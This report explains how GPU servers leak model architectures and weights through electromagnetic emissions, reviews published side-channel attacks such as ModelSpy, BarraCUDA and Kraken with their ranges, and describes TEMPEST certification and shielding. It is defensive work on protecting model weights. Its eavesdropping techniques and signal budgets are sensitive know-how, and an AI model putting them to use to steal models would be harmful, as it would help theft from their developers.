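# Emission-certified equipment or shielded facilities for GPU servers

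## Compromising emanations and the two places to stop them

Compromising emanations are unintended signals from electronic equipment that reveal the information inside it to anyone who intercepts and analyses them. They include radio waves and small voltages that travel out along a power cord or a water pipe. TEMPEST, a US government code name and not an acronym, covers both the study of these signals and their suppression. Governments have worried about them since the Second World War, mainly because of cipher machines and embassy computers. The same physics applies to the servers that run large AI models. A model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it work, must be unencrypted while a chip computes with them.

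A buyer of GPU servers (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the accelerator chips that do most AI computation) can stop compromising emanations at the server itself or in the space around it. The first option is to buy emission-certified equipment, which a national authority has approved as meeting a stated limit on emanations. The second is to put ordinary commercial machines inside a conductive enclosure, as small as a rack or as large as a hall, with filters on the cables that pass through it. A draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), protection that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the most capable states, uses the second option and specifies shielding at each rack.

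The choice between protecting the equipment and controlling its surroundings dates back to the discovery of compromising emanations. Jeffrey Friedman's *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem* (1972), a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recounts how a Bell Telephone researcher was testing an Army cipher device in 1943 when he noticed that an oscilloscope across the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. The spikes revealed the message. The Army doubted that anyone could exploit this in the field, so Bell's engineers set up about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre in New York, recorded for an hour, and three or four hours later had recovered about 75% of the text. Bell then built a shielded and filtered version of the machine, but it was more or less sealed up, so it had trouble shedding heat and was very hard to maintain. The Army rejected it and told commanders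 to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. Taken literally, that zone extended only about 50 feet from its centre, while Bell had read the traffic from about 80 feet away.

### How a server leaks

A digital chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch moves a pulse of charge. The changing current produces changing electric and magnetic fields, so each pulse emits a very weak signal. NSA's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995) lists switching transistors, oscillators and line drivers (the circuits that send data along a wire) among the sources, and adds that any circuit handling protected information can be a source.

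In a GPU server, these currents flow through conductors of different sizes. The loops inside the chip are too small to radiate well. The copper traces between chips are longer, and cables, which are longer still, often make the best antennas. Voltage converters beside the processor switch the incoming supply on and off hundreds of thousands of times a second or more, and the current they draw rises and falls with the processor's work.

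How well a cable radiates depends heavily on how the current gets back to where it started. Markus Kuhn (2003), in *Compromising emanations*, a Cambridge dissertation on eavesdropping, gives worst-case formulas for a pair of wires much shorter than the wavelength. If the current goes out on one wire and returns on the other (differential mode), the two fields nearly cancel:

E = 1.316 × 10⁻¹⁴ · f² · l · s · I / D

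If the current flows the same way on both wires and returns by some accidental route, such as stray capacitance to the floor (common mode), nothing cancels:

E = 1.257 × 10⁻⁶ · f · l · I / D

Here E is the field in volts per metre, f the frequency in hertz, l the cable length, s the gap between the wires, D the distance to the listener (all in metres) and I the current in amperes. For a one-metre cable with wires a millimetre apart, carrying a milliampere at 30 MHz, and a listener ten metres away, the formulas give about 1.2 microvolts per metre from the differential current and about 3,800 from the common-mode current, some three thousand times more. Kuhn says engineers can predict the differential part quite well but usually have to measure the common-mode part, because the stray capacitances that cause it are hard to estimate. A low-emission design therefore has to be tested in a laboratory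 to find out whether it works.

Signals that leave through space are radiated emissions, and signals that leave along metal are conducted emissions. A radiated signal can become a conducted one when a radio wave from a server reaches a nearby power line and travels along it out of the building. According to Friedman, radiated signals can travel half a mile or more in some cases, and conducted signals a mile or more. The two also need separate fixes. In 1951 the CIA reported reading plain text from the same model of Bell device a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Engineers fitted line filters, which dealt with the conducted signals fairly well but did not reduce the radiation through space.

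Pipes and air ducts count as conductors too. The 1995 guidance usually calls for a non-conductive section where the pipe leaves the protected area, which matters for liquid-cooled servers. NSA does not require filters on the power lines if the building's transformer is on land the defender controls and carries an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes, which a single dense rack of AI servers can now draw. A plausible reason is that the signals from many machines on one transformer mask each other. If so, the rule may not suit an AI cluster, because thousands of GPUs training one model work in step.

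Most of what a server emits is harmless. Kuhn notes that nearly all the energy it consumes becomes heat or intended signals, and only some of the rest varies with the data. A clock signal that stays the same whatever the chip is doing reveals only that the machine is on, even though it may be the strongest emission. A much fainter signal is compromising if its size or timing follows the data. By 1955 American engineers had modified teleprinters so that all the relays fired together, producing one spike per character instead of five. The height of the spike still varied with the character, so analysts could still read it quickly.

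### Decibels and distance

Engineers express these strengths in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. Twenty decibels is a tenfold change in field strength and a hundredfold change in power, so a shield rated at 60 dB cuts the field to a thousandth and the power to a millionth. Because the scale is logarithmic, successive losses add. If a wall removes 5 dB and a tenfold increase in distance removes 20 dB, the total loss is 25 dB, which leaves about one-eighteenth of the field. A unit after "dB" gives the reference level, so 30 dBµV/m means 30 dB above one microvolt per metre, or about 32 microvolts per metre.

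The rule of 20 dB per tenfold distance holds only in the far field, where the ratio between the wave's electric and magnetic fields is fixed. In the near field, closer to the source, that ratio depends on the source, and the fields of a small source weaken much faster with distance. For a small source, the near field ends at roughly a sixth of a wavelength, which is about 5 centimetres at 1 GHz and about 48 metres at 1 MHz. Fast data signals are therefore in the far field almost as soon as they leave the case. The slow ripple of a power converter may still be in the near field at the property line, and an eavesdropper would do better to look for it on the wiring.

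### Red and black

Security engineers classify equipment and lines as red if they carry unprotected sensitive information, and black if they carry only encrypted information or no sensitive information at all. The definition in NIST's *RED/BLACK concept* entry, taken from a 2022 US government glossary, refers to classified information, but the division also applies to a company guarding model weights. The GPUs, their memory and the links between servers are red. The encrypted line to the outside world, the lights and the telephone are black.

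Keeping red and black equipment apart takes physical distance, so that red signals do not leak onto black wires, and electrical separation, so that a red wire runs only to another red device or to an encryptor. The encryptor is difficult to isolate because it connects to both sides. In 1960, after failing to break the French diplomatic cipher, British intelligence tapped the telex cable from the French embassy in London. In Kuhn's retelling, the enciphered traffic carried a faint second signal, which was the plain text leaking through the cipher machine.

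Optical fibre helps a lot because glass neither radiates nor conducts these signals. But the converters at each end still contain ordinary electronics, and NSA treats a red fibre cable with a steel strengthening wire as a metal line.

### One signal, from chip to receiver

Suppose a GPU reads a block of weights from memory, and the pulses of current on the board vary with the numbers. The resulting signal escapes the server's metal chassis through seams, air vents and attached cables. Emission-certified equipment limits the signal up to this point with quieter circuits, tighter seams and filters on the power input. Beyond the chassis, the signal can be stopped by a shielded rack around the server and its neighbours, or by the walls of a shielded room or hall. After that, only distance and ordinary walls weaken the signal before it reaches the eavesdropper's receiver, which the defender can't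 control. Authorities can take both distance and walls into account by rating a site in zones.

Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), worked through an example of such a path, with an eavesdropper 30 metres from the source of a video signal in a quiet rural area. He calculated how strong the emission could be without the signal arriving stronger than the noise.

| Item | Contribution | What determines it |
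|---|---|---|
| Field at 1 m, in a 50 MHz band | 41 dBµV/m | The equipment |
| Directional antenna | +16 dB | The eavesdropper |
| Averaging 32 repeats of the signal | +15 dB | The eavesdropper, if the signal repeats |
| Distance, from 1 m to 30 m | −30 dB | The site |
| Building walls | −5 dB | The building, or a shield |
| Background radio noise | −27 dBµV/m | The surroundings |
| Receiver noise | −10 dB | The eavesdropper's equipment |
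| Signal relative to noise | 0 dB | |

Reducing a server's emissions by 20 dB weakens the signal that reaches an eavesdropper as much as adding 20 dB of shielding to the walls does, so either approach can substitute for the other.

The table shows this equivalence only for radiated signals. A conducted signal can still pass the wall unless a filter or a break in the conductor stops it. Certification does not always cover conducted signals either. According to NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), equipment at the strictest of the three US levels has acceptable conducted and radiated security on its own, while the two looser levels provide only radiated security, and only in a suitably protected environment.

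NSA warned in 1995 that a system can emit beyond its boundary even when every component meets the standard, because of the cables between the components and the way installers ground them. This warning is particularly relevant to GPU clusters, which have many boxes and cables. The same guidance allows the defender to shield the entire facility when a system is so large and complex that treating the equipment would be impossible or exorbitantly expensive, though NSA wanted a thorough cost comparison first.

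### Why interference limits do not show secrecy

Every commercial server already passes an emissions test, but electromagnetic-compatibility rules are meant to protect radio reception, so a pass does not show that the server is hard to eavesdrop on. CISPR 22, the international standard in force when Kuhn wrote, allowed a device for home use (Class B) to emit up to 30 dBµV/m, measured at ten metres, between 30 and 230 MHz. That limit is about 20 dB below the signal strength broadcasters aim for across their main reception area, which is at least 50 to 60 dBµV/m. The test's detector also weights brief pulses by how much they would annoy someone hearing them on an analogue receiver.

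An eavesdropper can point a directional antenna at the building, pick a quiet part of the spectrum away from broadcasts, and average a repeating signal to reduce the noise. Widening the receiver's bandwidth also helps, because the pulses from digital switching spread over a very wide band with their frequency components in phase. Ten times the bandwidth therefore gives ten times the pulse voltage but only about three times the noise voltage.

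After adjusting for distance and bandwidth, Kuhn found that his proposed security limit was 61 dB below the civilian Class B limit. In a 50 MHz band, Class B permits about 0.5 milliwatts of radiated power and his limit about 0.3 nanowatts. The signals from which he had read screens were between 10 and 240 nanowatts, so a display could emit about one two-thousandth of the power Class B allows and still be readable. Meeting a military interference standard does not guarantee security either, since the US standard for mobile Army and Navy equipment was 37 dB less strict than his limit for pulses of this kind. Data-centre servers commonly meet only the less strict Class A limits, so their gap would be wider than 61 dB.

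Kuhn proposed these figures for video signals, which repeat 60 to 90 times a second, so an eavesdropper can average the repetitions to reduce noise. He expected the analysis to hold for similar fast signals, such as those on a computer's internal buses, but he did not measure any GPU. Outsiders cannot check his limit against the official ones because NSA blacked out about half of its 1992 test standard, including the limits, before releasing it.

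### From certified devices to rated sites

The US government wrote its first national test standards in the 1950s and 1960s, and NATO began work on its own in the 1960s, all in secret. Ross Anderson's *Side Channels* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, says that NATO governments went on to spend billions of dollars a year on shielding equipment. Kuhn's 2005 conference slides describe a billion-dollar US market for certified equipment in 1990. After the Cold War ended, budgets shrank and officials concluded that usually nobody had been listening. They moved to commercial off-the-shelf equipment, sold without any emission-security features, and to zoning. Zoning means measuring how much a building and its grounds weaken a signal, putting the most sensitive machines furthest from the perimeter, and shielding only where that isn't enough. Anderson adds that, according to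 the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the main American targets for this kind of eavesdropping were the diplomatic missions to the United Nations in New York, and even there the Americans used it only against the few countries whose computers they could not infect with malware. An AI company with good software security and a street running past its building would be in a similar position to those countries.

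A buyer of GPU servers needs to know whether emission-certified equipment or a shielded facility gives more protection for the effort. The buyer also needs to know whether the cooling that kilowatt-class accelerators need rules out certified versions of them and, if it does not, why so few are sold. The answers depend in part on how much information can be recovered from a working GPU's emanations, and from how far away.

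## What has been recovered from GPU emissions, and at what distance

Eavesdropping on a GPU can reveal a model's architecture, some of its weights or, in principle, all of them. The architecture is the number, type and size of the network's layers, which are its successive stages of calculation. Researchers have recovered architectures from several metres away and through walls. They have recovered weights from small networks with a probe almost touching the chip. In one experiment they recovered a single weight from a metre away, but only because they already knew the seven weights before it. Nobody appears to have reported fully copying a trained network of realistic depth this way, let alone a frontier language model.

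A model's architecture can be recovered from farther away than its weights because it produces slower changes in the GPU's power draw and radio emissions. These rise and fall from layer to layer because layers differ in how long they take and how much data they move. A weight affects only which bits flip in a register (a small store inside the processor) at one instant, while thousands of unrelated bits flip around it.

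### Architecture, from millimetres to metres

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, put a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable, so an eavesdropper still had to reach the machine. On an Nvidia Titan V, a high-end desktop card, their software identified which operation the GPU was running with 96.8% accuracy, and it reconstructed the sequence of operations perfectly for 40 of 64 test networks. The signal depended on the type of operation, not the values being computed, so it did not reveal the network's weights.

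A year later Liang, Zhan and colleagues, in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, moved the antenna to 2 metres from a computer with an RTX 2080 gaming card, and then put a 16-centimetre drywall partition between them. They picked up a 1.7 GHz signal from the card's memory clock, whose strength varies with memory traffic much as an AM radio signal's does with sound. The work was preliminary. The researchers recognised the layers by eye, gave no accuracy rate and said that the method could not recover weights. Manufacturers vary this clock's frequency slightly so that their cards pass interference tests, which spreads the energy over a band and lowers its peak. The team was able to undo the spreading, so it gave little protection against eavesdropping.

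The strongest result so far comes from ModelSpy, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* at a security conference in February 2026. They tested five consumer cards, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 4060 Ti, running 260 networks that their software had not been trained on. The receiver fitted in a backpack, picked up signals at about 5 GHz and needed no access to the computer. From one metre away, ModelSpy identified layer types with 97.6% accuracy and layer settings, such as size, with 94.0%. The recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

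The 97.6% is the share of moments in the recording that the software labelled with the right layer type, so layers that take longer to run count for more. The reconstructions needed about one correction for every seven layers on average, and one for every five on ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network. These errors mattered little in practice, since four networks rebuilt from their emissions and trained on the original data came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy.

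On one card, an RTX 3060 Ti, they also varied the conditions:

| Condition | Layer types correct | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, nothing in between | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind a wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| 5 m | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| 7 m | 42.3% | |

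Distance weakened the attack far more than ordinary walls, which made almost no difference. In open space the field weakens by only about 3 dB between 5 and 7 metres, so given the drop in performance over that stretch, the signal at 5 metres must have been close to the weakest that the software could use. At the same rate of weakening with distance, a modest 20 dB of shielding would shorten a range of 6 metres to about 60 centimetres. But an eavesdropper can offset signal loss with a better antenna, and in a preliminary trial with a parabolic antenna the attack worked from more than 10 metres.

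ModelSpy also depends on training with similar hardware. When the team trained it on one generation of GPUs and tested it on another, its average accuracy in identifying layer types fell to 70.5%. It reconstructed variants of BERT, an early language model, with about one error in eleven layers. The team reports that the layers of Llama, a newer language model, are also visible in the signal, but did not reconstruct that model.

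A stolen architecture is useful to a rival and helps an attacker design inputs that fool the model, but it doesn't give the thief the trained model. The retrained copies did well because the researchers had the training data and could afford the training, which is most of the cost of a frontier model.

### Weights, mostly with a probe at the chip

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to extract weights from a GPU through its physical emissions. They targeted the Nvidia Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small boards for cameras and robots, and assumed an attacker who could open the device and place a probe inside. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network on one board, and 316 from a single layer on the other. This took up to 20 million recordings on the Jetson Nano, collected over ten days, and up to 3 million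 on the Orin Nano. Each weight then took five or six minutes to compute. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one computer about eleven years, although the work is easy to divide among many computers.

Larger models mostly run on tensor cores, GPU circuits that specialise in multiplying matrices. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from tensor cores for the first time. With a probe at the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings per weight on average, while the earlier attack had often needed millions. They sampled the signal 20 billion times a second, while ModelSpy used 10,000 samples a second. They also chose the network's inputs to isolate one weight at a time. An attacker could not do this to a language model, because it first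 converts each word into a fixed set of numbers.

The same team then tried a desktop RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, from 25 centimetres away and from 100 centimetres through glass. The number of tokens (words or word fragments) the model generated was plainly visible in the signal. Statistical tests at 25 centimetres also showed that the signal depended slightly on the weights. To test whether an attacker could exploit this, the researchers took the eighth weight in each of three matrices, assumed the attacker knew the first seven, and ranked 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings from a metre away, the true value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Horvath and colleagues call the far-field attack a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

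They suggest that a thief may not need every weight. Many developers adapt an openly available model by training a small set of additional weights, and only those would be secret. If a company trained its own model from scratch, the thief still needs all the weights.

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recovered output words and the gist of prompts from a small language model. The model ran on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5, not a GPU, and the probe was placed against the board.

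### Copying a whole model

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues judged that they lacked the computing resources to extract a full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. They expected deeper layers to need no more recordings than shallow ones, at least for weights stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Three of them have since helped to show that this expectation underestimated the difficulty for an attacker.

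In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an eavesdropper who sees the leakage without noise, which no real eavesdropper can do. This attacker could extract an AES encryption key from fewer than ten recordings, but needed 5,000 to copy an eight-layer image network well enough to match its accuracy and 20,000 for an eleven-layer network. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, even 200,000 recordings and more than $5,000 of computing were not enough. Exact copies are harder, and can take more than 150,000 recordings even for simple networks.

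Rounding causes part of the difficulty. In the 16-bit format that many models use, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If a running total is 10 and the next product is 0.001 or 0.003, the total stays at 10 either way, so the emission at that step cannot reveal which weight was used. Also, unlike a cipher, which scrambles its data more at every step, a trained network throws away detail as it goes, so the inputs to its deep layers vary less and reveal less about the weights there. The networks in *BarraCUDA* had random weights, which largely hid this effect.

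Qaiss and colleagues then added noise at the level they inferred from the *BarraCUDA* measurements. With 12 million recordings of a trained network, the attacker recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, and 1.7% of the second layer's. For comparison, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. The team concludes that cleaner signals and more recordings are unlikely to be enough for copying full models, and that an attacker would need new techniques. This weakens the earlier judgement about states, because money buys better receivers and more computing more reliably than new techniques. However, models that compute with integers may be easier targets, though the team did not test this, and a thief who recovers only the early layers can train a replacement for the rest with less data.

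### What nobody has measured

All the GPUs in these experiments were consumer, workstation or embedded products. The only test found on a data-centre accelerator is reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power leads of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They did not try to recover model architectures or weights. Most of the useful signal was below about 20 kHz, so power-line filters matter more than shielded walls for blocking it. They measured the signal at the card, so it is unclear how much would remain after it passed through the server's power supply and the building's wiring.

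We found no published test of a server with several data-centre accelerators. One may come, since MATS, an AI safety research programme, describes on its *Gabriel Kulp* page a project that attaches sensors to a frontier data-centre GPU and tries to recover prompts, responses or weights, although that set-up also has a single GPU.

Large clusters may be harder to read because their many emitters mask each other. But GPUs that share the work of each layer run in step, so their emissions might reinforce the timing pattern that reveals the architecture. Each GPU would hold different weights, so the trace of any single weight should be harder to detect. Xiao and colleagues suggest that several antennas could separate the GPUs' signals, but leave this to future work. Masking would not stop an insider. Maia and colleagues easily isolated one GPU in a workstation with several, provided that the power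 cables were more than 7 millimetres apart.

States may also be well ahead of the published work. Their test limits are secret, and they can use larger antennas and better receivers, and listen for months. University teams took only five years to get from a sensor on the cable to equipment in a backpack 6 metres away. Reading an architecture from 60 metres instead of 6 would take another 20 dB in open space, and a large antenna could supply much of that. A defender should therefore assume that a capable state can learn the architecture of a model on a lone unshielded machine from outside the building, and perhaps on a cluster too. A better antenna would not be enough to copy the whole model, because it cannot undo rounding or restore the variety that deep layers have lost. There is no public evidence that any state has copied a model from its emissions.

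### Countermeasures the researchers propose

| Measure | Proposed by | Acts on | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal shielding | Horvath and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*), Horvath and colleagues (*Kraken*) | Surroundings | Hard to apply against a probe at the chip |
| Keeping strangers away from the hardware | Nvidia, in reply to *BarraCUDA* | Surroundings | Does not stop reception from outside |
| Jamming the 5–6 GHz band | Xiao and colleagues | Surroundings | Disrupts Wi-Fi |
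| Running other work on the same GPU | Liang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues | Device | Slows the real work |
| Inserting superfluous layers or steps | Liang and colleagues, Maia and colleagues | Device | Wastes computation and hides only the architecture |
| Feeding the model smaller inputs | Liang and colleagues | Device | May make the model perform worse |
| Shuffling the order of multiplications, or masking the numbers with random values | Horvath and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*), Horvath and colleagues (*Kraken*) | Device | Slows the computation |

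The device-side measures in the table all change the software or how the GPU is used, and most of them add computing time to every run. An operator with thousands of GPUs would have that overhead continually, whereas a metal enclosure doesn't slow the computation. Horvath and colleagues say that metallic shielding would solve the far-field problem without masking or shuffling, though they did not test a shield. To stop the radio signals in these studies, a shield would have to work at 1.7 GHz, at about 2.6 GHz (the RTX 4090's processor clock) and between 5 and 6 GHz.

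## How a device is certified as low-emission

To sell an emission-certified server, a company has to show a national authority that the signals escaping from the server are below an official limit. NATO sets its limits in SDIP-27, a restricted standard with Levels A, B and C. The United States sets its own in NSA's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92*, a 1992 test standard that the agency released in partly redacted form in 1999.

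### Levels and distances

The US levels run from I, for the highest containment of signals, to III, for the least, according to the definition in NIST's *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* entry. Vendors usually match them with NATO's levels like this:

| NATO | United States | Vendors' name for it | Distance that vendors quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | Level I | Full | 1 m |
| Level B | Level II | Intermediate | 20 m |
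| Level C | Level III | Tactical | 100 m |

The distances for the three levels come from secondhand sources. The vendor Interelectronix lists all three on its *TEMPEST* page. Lightware, which sells video equipment, gives 20 metres for Level B, and the trade site Test & Measurement Tips gives 100 metres for Level C. The trade site credits its diagram of the zones to Interelectronix, so these sources are not all independent. It also attributes the name "Level C" to NASA, presumably meaning NATO. The figures may well reflect how close an eavesdropper was expected to get when the standard was written, but outsiders cannot check this.

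In the US test, the antenna stands one metre from the device at every level, and the levels differ in how strong a signal they allow there. NSA warned that a device can pass and still radiate compromising signals beyond one metre. The actual differences between the levels are secret, but they can be estimated if the quoted distances are right. A Level B device would then be allowed to produce the same field at 20 metres as a Level A device does at one. By the far-field rule of 20 dB per tenfold distance, Level B would be about 26 dB looser than Level A, and Level C 40 dB looser.

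NSA redacted most of the numbers but left most of the procedure readable. Outsiders can see how to set up the test room, what a test plan and a report must contain, and how accurate the measurements must be. Besides the limits, NSA withheld the required frequency ranges, most of the guidance on test data, and the highest data rate to which the standard applies. The missing data rate matters for AI because the memory beside a modern accelerator sends several gigabits a second down each wire, and it is unclear whether a 1992 standard covers rates that high.

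SDIP-27 is newer. NATO's *Technical and Implementation Directive on Introducing Secure Systems and Solutions* (2021) cites a May 2016 version, but only by title and date. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also keeps part of its test basis classified. It discloses the details only to manufacturers who can show a legitimate interest and whose security the economics ministry has confirmed.

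### A certification, step by step

The American procedure applies to complete equipment. The NSA calls a test of a single part, such as a power supply, "meaningless from a TEMPEST standpoint". A buyer therefore cannot get a low-emission server by installing certified accelerator cards in an ordinary one.

Testers normally work in a shielded room to keep outside signals out of the measurement. The device stands on a copper or brass plate bonded to the room's wall. The machines that feed it data stay outside, because they handle the same data and their emissions could be mistaken for the device's. The testers check that the remaining signals are below the limits when the device is off and everything else is on. They also have to check the room's power lines with a load within 25% of the current the device will draw. An AI server with eight one-kilowatt accelerators draws more than eight kilowatts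 once its processors and fans are included, so a laboratory equipped for desktop computers may lack both the filters and the cooling to test it.

The engineers then diagram how the red (unprotected) signals flow through the device over time. Under the outline test plan that NSA (1999) released with the standard, a signal counts as a new type if its format, code, timing, transfer method or parity changes. The engineers list every line that enters or leaves the device, including clock, ground and status lines, and justify any they leave untested. They also list potential carriers, such as a clock that times several circuits, because red data from one circuit could modulate the clock signal and leave the device on one of the clock's harmonics.

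The test plan also covers how the testers will run the device, what data they will feed it and what leaks they expect. NSA's sample plan lists transfers between the processor and memory as a red signal, and calls for a search for radiated signals in bands from 1 MHz to 10 GHz. That search would cover the signals between 1.7 and 6 GHz that researchers have picked up from GPUs. If the plan leaves out an operating mode without good reason, the accreditation does not cover that mode.

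Next, the testers run the device on known data in each mode, with doors, panels and cables as in normal use. They choose data that exercises every representative combination of conditions and is easy to recognise in a noisy signal. For instance, a test message might make a bus alternate between all ones and all zeros a thousand times a second. The testers take a copy of the red signal from inside the device and search for emissions correlated with it, meaning emissions that change in the same rhythm.

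To search for radiated signals, testers move an antenna around the device to find where it emits most, and repeat this at least once for every tenfold increase in frequency. If no spot stands out, they place the antenna near openings where signals are likely to escape, such as cable entries, air vents and doors. They use separate antennas for electric and magnetic fields. To search for conducted signals, they connect receivers to the power cord and to the black signal and control lines. When they find a correlated signal, they adjust the receiver's bandwidth until the signal is as clear as possible.

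A weak signal appears on an oscilloscope as a fuzzy band. If the band's lower and upper edges are at voltages E₁ and E₂, the testers calculate:

Peak-to-peak noise = E₂ − E₁

Signal = (E₁ + E₂) / 2

A band running from 2 to 6 millivolts therefore contains a 4-millivolt signal and 4 millivolts of noise.

The testers then compare the emissions with the limits. A correlated emission above the limit may still be harmless if it reveals nothing about the content, for example because it only marks the start of each transfer. The testers must decide whether such an emission reveals content, and the government can overrule them. They do not have to decide this for emissions below the limit unless the sponsoring agency asks, so a certified device may still emit compromising signals below the limit. In a simpler method, the testers record the strongest emissions at each frequency, whatever their cause.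 If these are below the limit, any data-carrying signals hidden in them must be too.

Field measurements must be accurate to within 2 dB at frequencies below 1 GHz and within 4 dB above that. With a 4 dB error, the true field could be almost 60% stronger than the reading, so a device that barely passes at 5 GHz may actually exceed the limit.

The final report contains graphs of the emissions against the limits, recordings of each type of correlated signal and a description of the parts that suppress emissions. NSA allows shorter paperwork for Level III, but it must still record any installation details the device needed to pass, such as a particular way of grounding it. A buyer who installs the device differently can no longer rely on the test result.

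### What engineers change to pass

Makers of certified equipment often start with a commercial product. Spectrum Control's *TEMPEST Hardened IT Equipment* page describes its machines as leading commercial equipment that has been upgraded, redesigned and tested. Such makers cannot redesign the accelerator chip, so most of their work has to be on the boards, case and cables.

The most direct change is to make the circuits quieter. A digital pulse with sharp edges contains more high frequencies than one with gentle edges, and its spectrum falls off steeply only above a frequency of about

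f = 1 / (π · t)

where t is the time the signal takes to switch. For a switching time of one nanosecond, that is about 320 MHz, and for a tenth of a nanosecond, about 3.2 GHz. Engineers can slow down a keyboard's signals without anyone noticing. They cannot do this to an accelerator's memory links, which need fast edges to carry several gigabits a second, so an AI server has to rely more on containment.

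Metal covers over individual circuits and voltage converters stop some emissions before they reach the case. The case leaks at its seams, because a narrow slot radiates well once it is about half a wavelength long. At 5 GHz that is 3 centimetres, less than the gap between the screws on many server lids. Conductive gaskets, springy strips of metal or metal-coated material, close the seams between the screws.

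A filtered connector diverts high-frequency currents into the case before they can reach the cable outside. A ferrite, a ring of magnetic ceramic around a cable, impedes common-mode current, the kind that radiates most strongly. Both work well on power cords and slow control lines. On a fast network cable, the filter would have to block the same frequencies that carry the data, so designers use optical fibre instead and keep the converter inside the shielded case. A metal honeycomb over the vents blocks radio waves and lets air through, though it reduces airflow somewhat.

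Many of these measures depend on tight mechanical contact. A technician who leaves a gasket out of place can undo much of the reduction in emissions without affecting how the server runs, which helps explain why the German rules on repairs are so strict.

### Device sets and the German rules

BSI approves device sets, not components for buyers to combine as they like. BSI's *Glossary* defines a device set as a combination of devices and components that is ready for use and approved as a complete unit. A desktop computer with its screen, keyboard and mouse is one device set. A new system built entirely from parts that BSI has already approved in other systems is still a new product and needs its own approval.

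There are four classes of approved device. Level A is the strictest, and the other three are named after the zones of a site where they may be used. According to BSI's *Availability of shielded devices* page, a Level A device must have very low emissions both through space and along cables, which noticeably raises its price. Many unmodified commercial devices meet the requirements of the loosest class, Zone 3. An older guide, BSI's *S 4.89 Emission security*, suggests that a Zone 1 device often gives private companies enough protection, so an AI company may not need Level A.

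BSI processes an application to approve a new product only if it comes with proof that a federal authority needs the product, such as tender documents. So an AI company could not get a new server approved on its own initiative, although BSI allows approved hardware to be sold and used outside government.

BSI or an authorised laboratory first tests a production model in a realistic configuration. BSI lists three laboratories for Level A and eight for the zone classes. For Level A, the manufacturer must also supply a technical report, test software and any hardware the testers need.

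After that, every unit has to pass a short test before it handles classified information. According to BSI's *Emission tests for devices* page, the test is tailored to the type of device. For Level A, it uses special equipment to check the areas that are critical for that model, while the zone classes use a shortened version of the standard zone measurement. The Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2012) directed laboratories to test each unit where the prototype was weakest, usually by repeating the radiated test that the prototype came closest to failing. This should catch a badly fitted gasket where the design has little margin, but it is less likely to catch a new leak in an area where the prototype performed well.

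The American approach in the 2000s gave more weight to the manufacturer's production controls. NSA's *TEMPEST Certification Program* page describes certification as evidence that the product met the standard and that the company had the controls to make later units equally good. The agency did not certify prototypes, according to NSA's *TEMPEST Level I* (2009) page, and a product stayed certified only while it met the standard and the company followed the programme's rules. NSA kept separate lists of products with confirmed deficiencies and of products whose certification it had suspended or terminated.

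In Germany, an approved device set must stay in its tested configuration until it reaches the customer, and it comes with a list of its components and cables. BSI sets these conditions for changing it:

- The owner may replace a component with one on the approved equipment list, and the unit must then pass the short test.
- Fitting an unlisted component creates a new product without approval, even if the original part is no longer available or the new one is better. The manufacturer has to work out the suppression measures again and apply for approval of the whole set.
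- Adding a component, such as a second monitor or a network card, voids the approval.
- The owner may remove a component, but must seal the opening it leaves and have the unit pass the short test.

Suppliers may not pack untested components or cables with the product. If they enclose anything not on the component list, they must mark it "Not permitted". They must also reject units with visible defects, such as a loose seal or a detached ferrite.

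### An illustration: a server with eight accelerators

No test plan for an AI server appears to be public. The following hypothetical example shows how NSA's outline and BSI's conditions might apply to such a server. It has eight accelerators, two ordinary processors, storage drives, network cards and a small management computer that lets staff control the server remotely.

Its main red signals would be:

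| Red signal | Path | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Weights being loaded | Drives to processor memory to accelerators | Start-up, change of model |
| Weights in use | Each accelerator's memory to its chip | Training and inference |
| Partial results | Between the accelerators | Training and inference |
| Gradients (corrections to the weights) | Between accelerators, and to other servers | Training |
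| Saved copies of the model | Accelerators to drives | Training |
| Prompts and answers | Network cards to accelerators and back | Inference |

The testers would treat the power cords, status lights and management port as black lines and check them for red signals. They would also check any metal coolant pipes for red signals, and they would list the voltage converters as potential carriers.

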